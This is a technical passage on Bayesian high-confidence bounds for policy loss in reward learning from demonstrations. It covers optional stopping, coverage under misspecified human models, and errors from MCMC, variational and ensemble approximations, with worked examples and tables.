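The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. With the VaR bound, people needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations than the simulated teacher, probably because they chose informative states. The participants' demonstrations were suboptimal 14 per cent of the time in the grid and 8 per cent in the driving task. The researchers knew each participant's reward function, so they could have counted early stops, but they reported ratings. Ratings are weaker evidence because a person looking at a policy may miss the rare mistakes that the bound is meant to catch.

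### Checking after every demonstration

A robot that checks its bound after every demonstration has many chances to pass by luck. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and they disagree about how much it matters.

Suppose the person in the route example is careless, with $\beta = 0.1$, and the agent knows this. The agent asks at the fork up to ten times and stops as soon as the 0.95-VaR falls below 1. It stops and chooses the shortcut whenever the probability that red costs 20 is 5 per cent or less. A second agent collects all ten answers and then checks the VaR once. The table gives exact probabilities.

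| | Checks after every answer | Checks once, after ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wrongly settling on the shortcut, if red costs 20 | 29% | 2.3% |
| Share of shortcut decisions that are wrong, if red costs 20 for a tenth of people | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Share of shortcut decisions that are wrong, if red costs 20 for half of people | 23% | 2.7% |

In the first row, 29 of every 100 people who detest red cells end up with an agent that walks across red. In 18 of those 29 cases, the agent stops after a single careless answer, so the harm comes from deciding on little data as well as from the number of checks.

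The second row supports the Bayesian defence of repeated checking. Whenever the agent settles on the shortcut, the posterior probability that this choice is wrong is at most 5 per cent. The posterior depends only on the answers, so earlier checks don't change it. If people's preferences follow the agent's prior, the share of wrong decisions stays below 5 per cent. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) discusses this property, called calibration, for any stopping rule. Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, explain why an agent can't just keep asking until it passes. If the posterior probability of a hypothesis is 0.94 now, its expected value after the next observation is still 0.94.

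Calibration requires the prior to match the population, as the third row shows. If the penalty for red is 20 for half of the people instead of a tenth, 23 per cent of the frequent checker's shortcut decisions are wrong, compared with 2.7 per cent for the patient agent. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that most priors used in practice are defaults that do not express anyone's real beliefs, and that resistance to optional stopping can then fail. ActiveVaR and the work on demonstration sufficiency both use a uniform prior over reward weights, which looks like such a default.

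Zhou and Ji calculate how often a drug trial wrongly declares success if it stops as soon as the posterior probability that the drug works exceeds 0.95. For a drug with no effect and a trial of up to 1,000 patients, the rate is 5 per cent with one analysis, 13 per cent with five and 39 per cent with an analysis after every patient. A regulator who must approve many drugs cares about this rate, just as a robot manufacturer should care about customers with unusual preferences.

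Sampling error is a separate problem that the Bayesian defence does not cover. Each check uses a new set of reward samples, and with $\delta = 0.05$ the computed bound has a 5 per cent chance of falling below the true VaR. Over 20 checks with independent samples, the chance that this happens at least once is 64 per cent. The remedy is to divide $\delta$ by 20, which only moves the bound from the 962nd of 1,000 sorted losses to roughly the 970th. Drawing more samples makes the remaining errors smaller.

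ActiveVaR and the demonstration-sufficiency method use the same $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at every check, without correcting for repeated checks. PAC-EIG's standard also concerns only the posterior at the moment of stopping. The simulations by Trinh and colleagues count errors at the point where the robot stopped, so their low error rates include any errors caused by repeated checking. But their main tests used a perfect demonstrator, who never gives the careless answers that cause false stops in the route example. Their scores average over many random tasks, so they don't show whether errors are concentrated among a few kinds of reward.

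Drug trials can correct for repeated checks by adjusting their stopping thresholds. The trial of the BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccine used a Bayesian design with four planned interim analyses, and its designers set the thresholds to keep the overall rate of false success at 2.5 per cent. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that emphasizes simulating the whole procedure and, where appropriate, adjusting its thresholds to meet a target error rate.

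A robot manufacturer could do the same by simulating careless teachers with each plausible reward function and raising $\alpha$ until early stops are rare for all of them. In the route example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the chance of wrongly settling on the shortcut from 29 to 4.4 per cent. At 0.99, the agent needs at least three answers before it can choose the shortcut, and the share of all agents that settle on it within ten answers falls from 88 to 75 per cent.

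## What does 95% confidence promise about the true reward?

A manufacturer can simulate careless teachers with each plausible reward function to find out how often the robot goes wrong for each kind of customer. The "95 per cent" attached to a bound on policy loss usually refers to something other than this error rate, and it can have more than one meaning. We assume for now that the sampler draws exact, independent samples from the reward posterior, so that we can set aside computational errors.

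### Three meanings of 95 per cent

Sampling confidence ($1-\delta$) is the probability, over the draw of reward samples, that the reported loss is at least as high as the posterior's VaR. Posterior probability ($\alpha$) is the probability, given the observed demonstrations, that the policy's loss under the true reward is within the bound. Coverage is how often the bound would hold for one person with a fixed reward if that person gave fresh demonstrations many times.

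Drawing more samples improves only the estimate of the VaR. If the posterior is wrong about the person, even a million samples will give a precise estimate of the wrong VaR. Trinh and colleagues call demonstrations sufficient when the posterior probability, given those demonstrations, that the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ is at least $\alpha$.

If the true reward is one more draw from the posterior and the losses have no ties, its loss falls within the bound with probability 96.1 per cent. This is because the bound is the 962nd smallest of 1,000 sampled losses, which lies on average at the 96.1st percentile. Multiplying the sampling confidence by the posterior probability, $0.95 \times 0.95$, does not give this probability.

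### Right on average, wrong for some people

Coverage is correct on average if the prior and the human model are both right. To see why, draw a true reward $R^*$ from the prior and let a demonstrator with that reward produce demonstrations $D$ exactly as the likelihood assumes. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior $P(R \mid D)$ is then the distribution of $R^*$ given $D$. Let $b(D)$ be the VaR of the policy's loss under this posterior. The definition of a quantile gives

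$$\Pr\big(L(\pi, R^*) \le b(D) \mid D\big) \ge \alpha \quad \text{for every } D,$$

and averaging over $D$ preserves the inequality. The policy may depend on $D$, because $D$ is fixed when the inequality is applied.

For a finite list of rewards, the same average can be split by reward:

$$\sum_R P(R)\,\Pr\big(L(\pi, R) \le b(D) \mid R^* = R\big) \ge \alpha.$$

Each probability in the sum is the coverage for one reward. The inequality constrains only their weighted average, so a reward with a small prior probability can have very low coverage.

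In the route example, an agent that has seen no demonstrations at the fork assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to red-cell penalties of 1, 3 and 20. The shortcut's loss is zero under the first two penalties and 15 under the third, so its 0.90-VaR is zero. This bound holds for 90 per cent of people, as promised, but never for the 10 per cent who detest red cells.

Demonstrations improve a bound's coverage if they include relevant choices. Suppose the person is careless, with $\beta = 0.1$, the agent has the correct value of $\beta$, and $\alpha$ is 0.95. If the penalty for red is 20, the bound for the shortcut has 82 per cent coverage after one choice at the fork and 98 per cent after ten. Demonstrations that never pass the fork do not change the coverage, however many there are.

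The accuracy Brown and Niekum measured on their 200 grids is average coverage, because they drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior. Trinh and colleagues also report accuracy over many randomized tasks. On 5-by-5 grids with four features, their bounds almost always held and were close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Neither test shows whether the few failures involved a particular kind of reward.

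### Demonstrators who are noisier than assumed

Brown and Niekum tested what happens when the human model is wrong by simulating a demonstrator that took an optimal action with probability 0.8 at each step and a random one otherwise. They computed 0.95-VaR bounds on 200 grids for several values of $\beta$. Values of $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the feature-count bound. At $\beta = 50$, the bounds often fell below the true loss. This value is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier papers had used for expert demonstrations.

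Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 50$, an action is about 150 times less likely than the best one if it is worse by 0.1, and about 70 billion times less likely if it is worse by 0.5. The simulated demonstrator chose each wrong action about 5 per cent of the time, no matter how much worse it was. Under the true reward, the model gives such mistakes a probability near zero, so the posterior shifts to reward functions under which those actions are almost as good as the best one. Brown and Niekum call this overfitting to the noise.

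No value of $\beta$ describes this demonstrator correctly, because Boltzmann mistakes become rarer as they become more harmful and this demonstrator's did not. The good results at moderate values therefore show that the bound can work despite some mismatch. Setting $\beta$ too low also seems safer than setting it too high, since the bounds became looser as $\beta$ fell, but the robot then needs more demonstrations to reach the same tolerance.

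More data does not correct for a wrong $\beta$, and can make its effects worse. Suppose the penalty for red is 20 and the person's $\beta$ is 0.1, so they take the detour 82 per cent of the time. The table gives the coverage of the shortcut's 0.95-VaR for an agent that knows $\beta$ and for one that assumes it is 1.

| Choices observed at the fork | Agent assumes $\beta = 0.1$ (correct) | Agent assumes $\beta = 1$ |
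|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 98% | 43% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 17% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 6% |

If $\beta$ were 1, someone for whom red costs 20 would take the shortcut about three times in ten million. So when the agent compares a cost of 20 with a cost of 3, one careless shortcut outweighs about seven detours. The actual person takes the shortcut in more than one of every eight choices, so evidence for a cost of 3 keeps accumulating. After eight detours and two shortcuts, the agent puts the probability that red costs 20 at about one in a million.

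*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule for independent observations. If the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, is the average of $\ln(p/q)$, where $p$ is the true probability of what happens and $q$ the predicted one. Here it is 1.29 if the penalty for red is 3, 2.26 if it is 20 and 2.81 if it is 1. The candidate with a penalty of 3 predicts 12 per cent detours when the true figure is 82 per cent, but relative entropy is even higher for the other two because each is nearly certain of something that then sometimes fails to happen.

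This example is harsher than necessary because the agent considers only a few candidate costs. An agent that considered every possible cost would infer a cost of 6.5, which reproduces the observed frequency exactly. It would correctly prefer the detour but estimate the shortcut's loss at 1.5 instead of 15.

### What a tolerance of 0.1 means

A wrong $\beta$ can also be harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an error in $\beta$ alone never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies, if the observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy and may choose any reward function. Boltzmann choices depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the action values, so an agent that wrongly assumes $\beta = 1$ can divide every cost by ten, making white cost 0.1 and red 2, and match the person's behaviour everywhere.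 The agent in the table could not do this because white costs exactly 1 in all its candidates.

Requiring the absolute weights to sum to 1 rules out the same adjustment. But policy loss has no definite size without a requirement like this, and the choice of norm sets the units of the bound.

The same tolerance in these units permits different losses for different people. If the penalty is 1 for a white cell and 1 for a red cell, the weights sum to 2 before rescaling, and a tolerance of 0.1 permits a loss equivalent to 0.2 white cells. If the red penalty is 20 instead, the sum is 21 and the same tolerance permits a loss equivalent to 2.1 white cells.

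Adding a feature changes the units again. Suppose a designer adds "vases broken" to the list, the person gives it a weight of 79, and neither route has any vases. The weights now sum to 100, and the shortcut's loss falls from 0.71 to 0.15, although nothing about the two routes has changed. With a tolerance of 0.2, the robot would reject the shortcut under the old list and accept it under the new one.

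The norm also changes what $\beta$ means. With rescaled weights and $\beta = 10$, the effective $\beta$ per white cell is 5 for a person whose penalty for red is 1, and about 0.5 if the penalty is 20. Under this model, people with one strong dislike choose more carelessly about everything else. A value of $\beta$ that worked with one list of features may be wrong for another.

One way to avoid these units is to divide by a random policy's loss, as Trinh and colleagues do. Another is to express the loss in something the person understands, such as extra white cells walked. This requires a feature whose penalty is known and not close to zero. Comparing two policies avoids the need for a tolerance, but their order can still depend on the norm, as the rescaled route losses showed.

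### How much harm a small error can do

Some errors in the human model are dangerous even when tiny. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and the true reward can reach 0.5, which they consider very large.

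Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. An observer who assumes a discount factor $\gamma_1$ cannot detect an added reward of $\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the true discount factor is $\gamma_2$, the added terms no longer cancel. Their total over a run is

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_t \gamma_2^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

If the discount factor is off by 0.001 and values of $\Phi$ are around 1,000, the sum can matter as much as a reward of 1 at every step.

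This is a worst case over all reward functions. A short list of features with a fixed norm usually excludes such extreme shaping, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid the problem, provided the restricted set still contains the true reward. They also prove that no continuous human model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. This is partly because someone who barely cares about a task acts almost at random, and would act almost the same way with the opposite preferences. Confusing the two is a severe error under their distance measure, even though that person has little at stake.

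Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about methods that infer the single best-fitting reward. They too prove a negative result, that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator very close to the assumed model for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. But the proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only around the exact actions in the data, and a mismatch that specific is unlikely to happen by accident.

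Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the relative entropy between the person's behaviour and the model, where $c$ measures the curvature. They also bound the relative entropy when the model has the wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this bound is 7.3. A model that assumed random choices would have a relative entropy of at most 1.4, so the bound is too loose to be useful here.

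The experiments by Hong and colleagues are stronger evidence than the formula. In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, they simulated demonstrators who had false beliefs about the environment, and in other tests demonstrators who were short-sighted or incompletely trained. Small errors in the assumed human model led to small errors in the reward. They also collected Lunar Lander runs from ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The reward estimate improved steadily as the assumed human model moved closer to this policy. But each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the confusions that Skalse and Abate describe had few ways to arise.

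Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real tasks lack, and measure error by the distance between parameters. Two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the features and the prior have already removed most of the ambiguity about the reward, and a designer who relies on Hong and colleagues' hopeful result has to show that they have.

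### Habits, missing features and priors

Random mistakes partly average out over many demonstrations, but systematic ones do not. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared inference that used the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator. On random MDPs and in a driving task, wrongly assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

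In one of their examples, a short-sighted person is in a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further off. The person goes to the nearby reward because the larger one is beyond the person's planning horizon. An observer who assumes the person plans far ahead concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. The person makes the same choice every time, so further demonstrations make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

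Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a person's reward and biases cannot both be learned from a single data set if the only further guide is a preference for explanations that are simple overall. Learning both requires some outside knowledge of how people err.

Demonstrations can look consistent even when the agent lacks a feature that matters to the person. Suppose the person avoids red cells only because every red cell in the training room is wet, and the agent has a feature for colour but none for water. The agent will correctly predict every choice in that room. In a new room, the shortcut crosses four white cells, one of them wet, and the detour crosses eight dry white cells. Under every reward sample the shortcut returns −4 and the detour −8, so the bound on the shortcut's loss is zero. If the true reward for a wet cell is −20, the shortcut actually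 returns −23 and its true loss is 15. No choice of $\alpha$ corrects the bound, because none of the samples includes a penalty for water.

The prior matters most when demonstrations are few, and even a uniform prior can make a reasonable preference very unlikely. Brown and Niekum's driving task has six weights whose absolute values sum to 1. Under a uniform prior over such weights, the probability that the penalty for collisions makes up more than 90 per cent of the total is $0.1^5/2$, or 1 in 200,000. Many drivers would find that weighting reasonable. The demonstrations have to outweigh the prior before the bound reflects how much such a driver minds a crash.

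*AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (2025) measures how a prior affects estimates of a known quantity, the share of spiral galaxies among 16,743 labelled examples. The prior comes from an AI model's predictions, and its strength is counted in imaginary observations. With 1,000 real labels, the 90 per cent intervals kept their coverage up to a strength of about 200. The same check is impossible for a real person's reward, because there is no complete set of labels to compare with.

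### A bound for one fixed truth

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound with the coverage that VaR lacks. They consider a countable list of theories, each of which gives a probability that an action causes harm. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior probability is at least $\eta$ times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm given by any remaining theory.

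Let $P(\tau^*)$ be the prior probability of the true theory, and let $\delta$ be the allowed probability that the bound ever fails when the true theory is fixed. If $\eta$ is below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, the bound holds at every moment and for every action with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof uses $1/P(\tau^* \mid \text{data})$, whose expected value never increases if the data come from $\tau^*$. The probability that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. If it never grows that much, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which is above $\eta$, so the theory stays on the list. This guarantee covers all times at once, so repeated checks need no correction.

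The same argument bounds policy loss if each reward function counts as a theory. In the route example, the cost of 20 has a prior probability of 0.1, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the threshold $\eta$ must be below 0.005. Suppose the agent knows that $\beta$ is 0.1 and sees the person take the shortcut once. The probability that red costs 20 falls to 3.4 per cent, which reduces the 0.95-VaR to zero, but the new bound is still 15. The agent excludes the cost of 20 only after a third shortcut in a row, and a person for whom red does cost 20 would produce that sequence 0.6 per cent of the time.

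The protection depends on the true reward's prior probability, which nobody knows. With a million equally likely reward functions, 95% confidence would require $\eta$ to be below $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and almost any reward that the data do not flatly contradict would stay on the list. A uniform prior over continuous weights gives each reward a probability of zero, so no positive $\eta$ is small enough.

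Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on an agent that chooses among ten options with uncertain rewards, where a reward that is too high causes an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so a guarantee at $\delta = 0.05$ requires $\eta$ below about 0.00005. With $\eta$ near 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. It rejected few actions when $\eta$ was near 1, and explosions were frequent.

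In a further test without the safeguard, the bound with a large $\eta$ held more often than the theorem required when averaged over all actions, but only because it held so often for the less dangerous ones. It was usually too low for actions with a 50 per cent chance of harm.

This bound also fails when the likelihood is wrong. The agent that assumes $\beta = 1$ and sees eight detours and two shortcuts gives the true cost a probability of one in a million. That is far below 0.005, so the agent excludes the true cost.

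### Using a guarantee that has conditions

One can reply that every guarantee has conditions, and that the conditions of Bayesian ones are at least explicit. The Hoeffding bound needs no prior and no $\beta$, but on Brown and Niekum's grids it was still above the largest possible loss after nine demonstrations. A conditional bound also helps show which assumption matters. If the bound is 0.1 at $\beta = 10$ and 3 at $\beta = 1$, the designer has reason to find out how careful the demonstrator was.

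It is sensible to compute the bound under several human models and priors and report the largest result. In the route example, the larger of the bounds for $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$ has coverage of at least 98 per cent after ten choices, because it is never below the bound from the correct model. This protects only against errors that someone thought to include, so it would not have revealed the wet floor.

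*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) describes a general test for posteriors, which involves drawing a true value from the prior, simulating data from it, and finding that value's rank among the posterior samples. Over many repetitions, all ranks should be equally common. If the lowest and highest ranks are too common, the posterior is too narrow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* checks calibration in random grid worlds by comparing its posterior with high-quality MCMC samples. Such tests can expose computational errors, but they assume that the human model is correct.

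True rewards are never observed, so tests on human data must use a substitute, usually preferences. *RewardUQ* judges reward models partly by whether their bounds on preference probabilities match the true probabilities. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of learning rewards from preferences and found the smallest calibration errors for their own method and for MCMC on a network's last layer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that ordinary preference training records a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference as the same label, which harms calibration. It recommends recording how confident annotators are.

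*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives intervals whose coverage approaches the stated level as the calibration set grows. Its theorem requires calibration examples with known reward values, drawn from the same distribution as the test cases and independently of them. Scores that annotators assign to answers fit these requirements, but a robot's demonstrator never states a reward, and a new policy that visits unfamiliar states changes the distribution.

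Accurate predictions of preferences are also weaker evidence of a correct reward function than they appear. The agent that wrongly assumes $\beta = 1$ and infers a penalty of 6.5 predicts that the person takes the detour at the fork 82 per cent of the time, which matches the observed rate, but it understates the shortcut's loss tenfold. A longer detour would expose the error. If the detour crossed 15 white cells instead of eight, the agent would predict that the person takes it 0.4 per cent of the time, but the actual rate would be 69 per cent.

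## What is left of the guarantee when the posterior is approximate?

Even with a correct human model, a bound can fail because the computed posterior is wrong. The reward samples may come from an MCMC chain that stopped too early, from a simple distribution fitted to the posterior, or from a few neural networks trained on the same data. Such errors affect a risk measure more than an average because they are often largest in the tail, where the posterior has little probability and a sampler draws few samples. The discussion below assumes that the human model, features and prior are correct, so the only errors come from computation.

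### How far an error in the posterior can move the risk

Write $P$ for the exact posterior and $Q$ for the approximation. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of reward functions. Suppose it is at most $e$. If a policy returns at least $x$ with probability $\alpha + e$ under $Q$, it does so with probability at least $\alpha$ under $P$. Therefore

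$$\mathrm{VaR}^P_{\alpha} \ge \mathrm{VaR}^Q_{\alpha+e}.$$

A designer who knows $e$ can still give a safe bound by computing the approximate VaR at the stricter level $\alpha + e$. With $e = 0.02$, the approximate 0.97-VaR replaces the 0.95-VaR, and for 1,000 independent samples the bound on policy loss moves from the 962nd sorted loss to about the 980th. When $e$ reaches $1-\alpha$, the stricter level is 1, and the only bound left is the worst return to which $Q$ gives any probability. If $e$ is larger than that, there is no bound, because $Q$ may have left out the whole tail.

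CVaR changes more gradually. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the posterior enters only through the average shortfall $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, \sigma - X)]$, divided by $1-\alpha$. The shortfall lies between zero and the range of possible returns, so its average changes by at most $e$ times that range. It also never changes faster than the return itself, so its average changes by at most the Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$ between the two return distributions, which is the least total distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other. Hence

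$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}^P_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}^Q_\alpha\big| \le \frac{e \times \text{range}}{1-\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|\mathrm{CVaR}^P_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}^Q_\alpha\big| \le \frac{W_1}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the route example, suppose that the computation moves 0.06 of probability from a red-cell cost of 20 to a cost of 3.

| Shortcut | Exact posterior | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of costs 1, 3 and 20 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.04 |
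| Average return | −6.5 | −5.5 |
| VaR at $\alpha = 0.95$ | −23 | −6 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.90$ | −23 | −12.8 |
| $\lambda$ above which BROIL takes the shortcut, at $\alpha = 0.90$ | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The average barely changes, but both risk measures now miss most of the risk. Because $e = 0.06$ exceeds the tail probability of 0.05, the VaR inequality gives no useful bound at $\alpha = 0.95$. It does give one at $\alpha = 0.90$, where the approximate 0.96-VaR of −6 equals the true 0.90-VaR. For CVaR, the first limit is $0.06 \times 19/0.1 = 11.4$ and the second is $0.06 \times 17/0.1 = 10.2$, which is exactly the error in the table.

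VaR can also jump when the approximate posterior is only slightly wrong. If the true probability of a cost of 20 is 0.051 and the approximation gives 0.049, the shortcut's 0.95-VaR moves from −23 to −6, while its 0.95-CVaR moves only from −23 to −22.7.

A cautious designer can build the error into CVaR directly. The worst posterior within distance $e$ of $Q$ takes $e$ of probability from the best outcomes and puts it on the lowest possible return, $x_{\min}$. This gives

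$$\mathrm{CVaR}^P_\alpha \ge \frac{e\,x_{\min} + (1-\alpha-e)\,\mathrm{CVaR}^Q_{\alpha+e}}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is −23, the true value. The formula requires knowing $x_{\min}$, the lowest possible return. If the absolute weights sum to 1, this is $-\max_j |\mu_j|$, where $\mu_j$ is the policy's total for feature $j$. The formula also requires $e$, which is harder to obtain because nobody observes it and it depends on how the samples were made.

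### Too few samples in the tail

Even with exact, independent samples from the posterior, the estimated CVaR of a return is too high on average. The formula for CVaR takes the maximum over a threshold $\sigma$, and when the number of samples is finite, that maximum partly fits random variation in the samples.

For the shortcut at $\alpha = 0.90$, the true CVaR is −23, but the estimate averages −18.6 with 20 samples, −21.6 with 200 and −22.5 with 2,000. Javed and colleagues kept 20 samples in their tests with demonstrations. With so few, there is a 12 per cent chance that none has a cost of 20, in which case the agent's samples contain no evidence of the danger.

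VaR has a confidence bound based on counting samples, and the cautious formula above gives one for CVaR. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of samples, the share of samples below a threshold understates the true probability by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$, for every threshold at once. Substituting this quantity for $e$ gives a lower bound on CVaR that holds with the same probability.

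With 1,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.039, so at $\alpha = 0.95$ the bound assigns the lowest possible return to more than three quarters of the tail. With 9,750 independent samples, the share falls to about a quarter.

### Chains that have not travelled far

The effective sample size of an MCMC chain is the number of independent samples that would estimate a quantity equally well,

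$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} r_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ places apart. Brown and Niekum choose the rank of their bound with a binomial formula for independent draws. Suppose that their method has 1,000 samples worth only 100 independent ones. The number of losses below the true VaR then varies about three times as much as the formula assumes, and the confidence at rank 962 drops from 95.7 to about 70 per cent. Thinning the list to 100 nearly independent losses restores the argument, but the bound is then the 99th of 100.

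The grid experiments used about 495 samples. A bound at $\alpha = 0.95$ needs at least 59 independent samples, so the chain has to produce at least one for every eight samples it keeps. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the minimum is 299, or about three for every five.

The settings of Bayesian REX, which learns from ranked runs, allow a rough estimate of how many independent samples its chain provides. For every game but Seaquest, Brown and colleagues propose new weights by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each of the 64 weights and rescaling the result to length 1. The proposed weights have a correlation of about 0.9992 with the current ones. If the posterior were flat and the chain accepted every proposal, the 195,000 steps after the warm-up would estimate a policy's average return about as precisely as 77 independent samples, and a 5th percentile about as precisely as 175.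 The 9,750 samples the paper retains cannot contain more information than the steps they came from.

With 175 effective samples, a margin at 95 per cent confidence would lower the bound by about 260 places in the sorted list instead of 35, and the tail has only 487 places. This estimate is only a guide, because a chain crosses a narrower posterior faster and rejected proposals slow it down. In Seaquest the steps were ten times larger, so small steps probably don't explain the idle player's high bound there.

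Effective sample size can also be high for a chain that has missed part of the posterior. Suppose two separate groups of reward functions explain the demonstrations well, with posterior probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the weights between them explain the demonstrations badly. A chain in the more probable group may never reach the other. Its samples mix well within that group, and every statistic computed from them describes only that group.

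The usual precaution is to start several chains in different places and check that they agree. If each chain's chance of ending up in a group equals that group's probability, four chains have a 19 per cent chance of finding the smaller group, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 59 chains. The minimum sample size for the bound is also 59, for the same reason. Widely scattered starting points improve the odds. Even when the chains find both groups, they don't show how likely each group is, because the number that end up in each depends on where they started.

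### Fitted distributions that leave out the tail

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. It takes a family of simple distributions, such as normal ones, and finds the member $Q$ with the smallest relative entropy, or KL divergence, from $Q$ to the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ln \frac{Q}{P}\right].$$

The average is over $Q$, so a region where $Q$ has no probability contributes nothing. Suppose $Q$ equals $P$ except that it drops the worst 5 per cent of reward functions and rescales the rest. The ratio $Q/P$ is then $1/0.95$ wherever $Q$ has any probability, and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.95) = 0.051$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The 0.95-VaR computed from $Q$ is only the 0.9025-VaR under $P$, and no CVaR computed from $Q$ includes the dropped cases.

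A divergence of 0.051 is tiny by the field's standards. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) note in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that the divergence of a variational fit can easily range from 1 to nearly 500. An optimizer will therefore drop the worst 5 per cent for almost any improvement in the fit elsewhere. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, would be infinite here, but minimizing it requires averages over the posterior, which nobody can yet sample.

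Huggins and colleagues also prove that the true variance can be any number of times larger than the fitted variance even when the divergence is below 0.12. Their example fits a standard normal distribution to a Student t-distribution whose degrees of freedom approach 2. For the limiting t-distribution, the 0.99-VaR of a loss is 7.0 and the CVaR is 14.1, whereas the normal fit gives 2.3 and 2.7. If the reward weights have a fixed length, every return is bounded and such long tails can't occur, but a fit can still miss a region of the posterior.

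A common shortcut, the mean-field approximation, treats the weights as independent. This suits reward learning poorly because demonstrations often determine a combination of weights better than each weight separately. Suppose every red cell in the demonstrations was also wet, and the agent has a feature for each property. The data then constrain the sum of the two weights much more than how that sum is divided between them.

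If the posterior is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight and a correlation of −0.9, the best independent fit gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.44. For a wet red cell, as in the demonstrations, the fit overstates the uncertainty, giving a standard deviation of 0.62 instead of 0.45. For a dry red cell, which no demonstration contained, it gives 0.44 instead of 1 and so understates the risk.

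### Five networks and fifty dropout masks

In deep learning, ensembles and dropout are two quicker substitutes for a posterior. An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points, and the spread of their predictions is used to measure uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random part of a single network at each training step. Repeating this after training gives a different prediction for each mask, which is the pattern of parts switched off.

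Five networks are very few for estimating the tail of the return distribution. Even if they were independent draws from the exact posterior, the lowest of their returns would fall in the worst 5 per cent of that distribution only 23 per cent of the time.

In an appendix, Brown and colleagues compare Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five networks and with 50 dropout masks on the last layer of one network. They evaluate the same partly trained agents, A to D, and the idle player. The table gives the 5th percentile of the predicted returns.

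| Game | Dropout: idle | Dropout: A to D | Ensemble: idle | Ensemble: A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −3,385.7 | −1.5 to 11.0 | −5,643.7 | −304.0 to −63.7 |
| Breakout | 3,912.4 | 5.2 to 28.5 | −95,987.2 | −2,140.0 to −506.3 |
| Enduro | 849.8 | 398.0 to 422.3 | −3,875.9 | −157.4 to 270.3 |
| Seaquest | 10,478.5 | 49.5 to 214.2 | −28,209.7 | −889.3 to −320.9 |
| Space Invaders | −8.6 | 0.8 to 15.6 | −311.9 | −136.8 to 9.0 |

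No method is best at both ranking the four agents and placing the idle player below them. Dropout ranks the agents correctly in all five games but puts the idle player last in only two. The ensemble puts the idle player last in all five but ranks the agents correctly only in Space Invaders. Bayesian REX ranks the agents correctly in every game but Seaquest, where it reverses a near-tie, and puts the idle player last in three.

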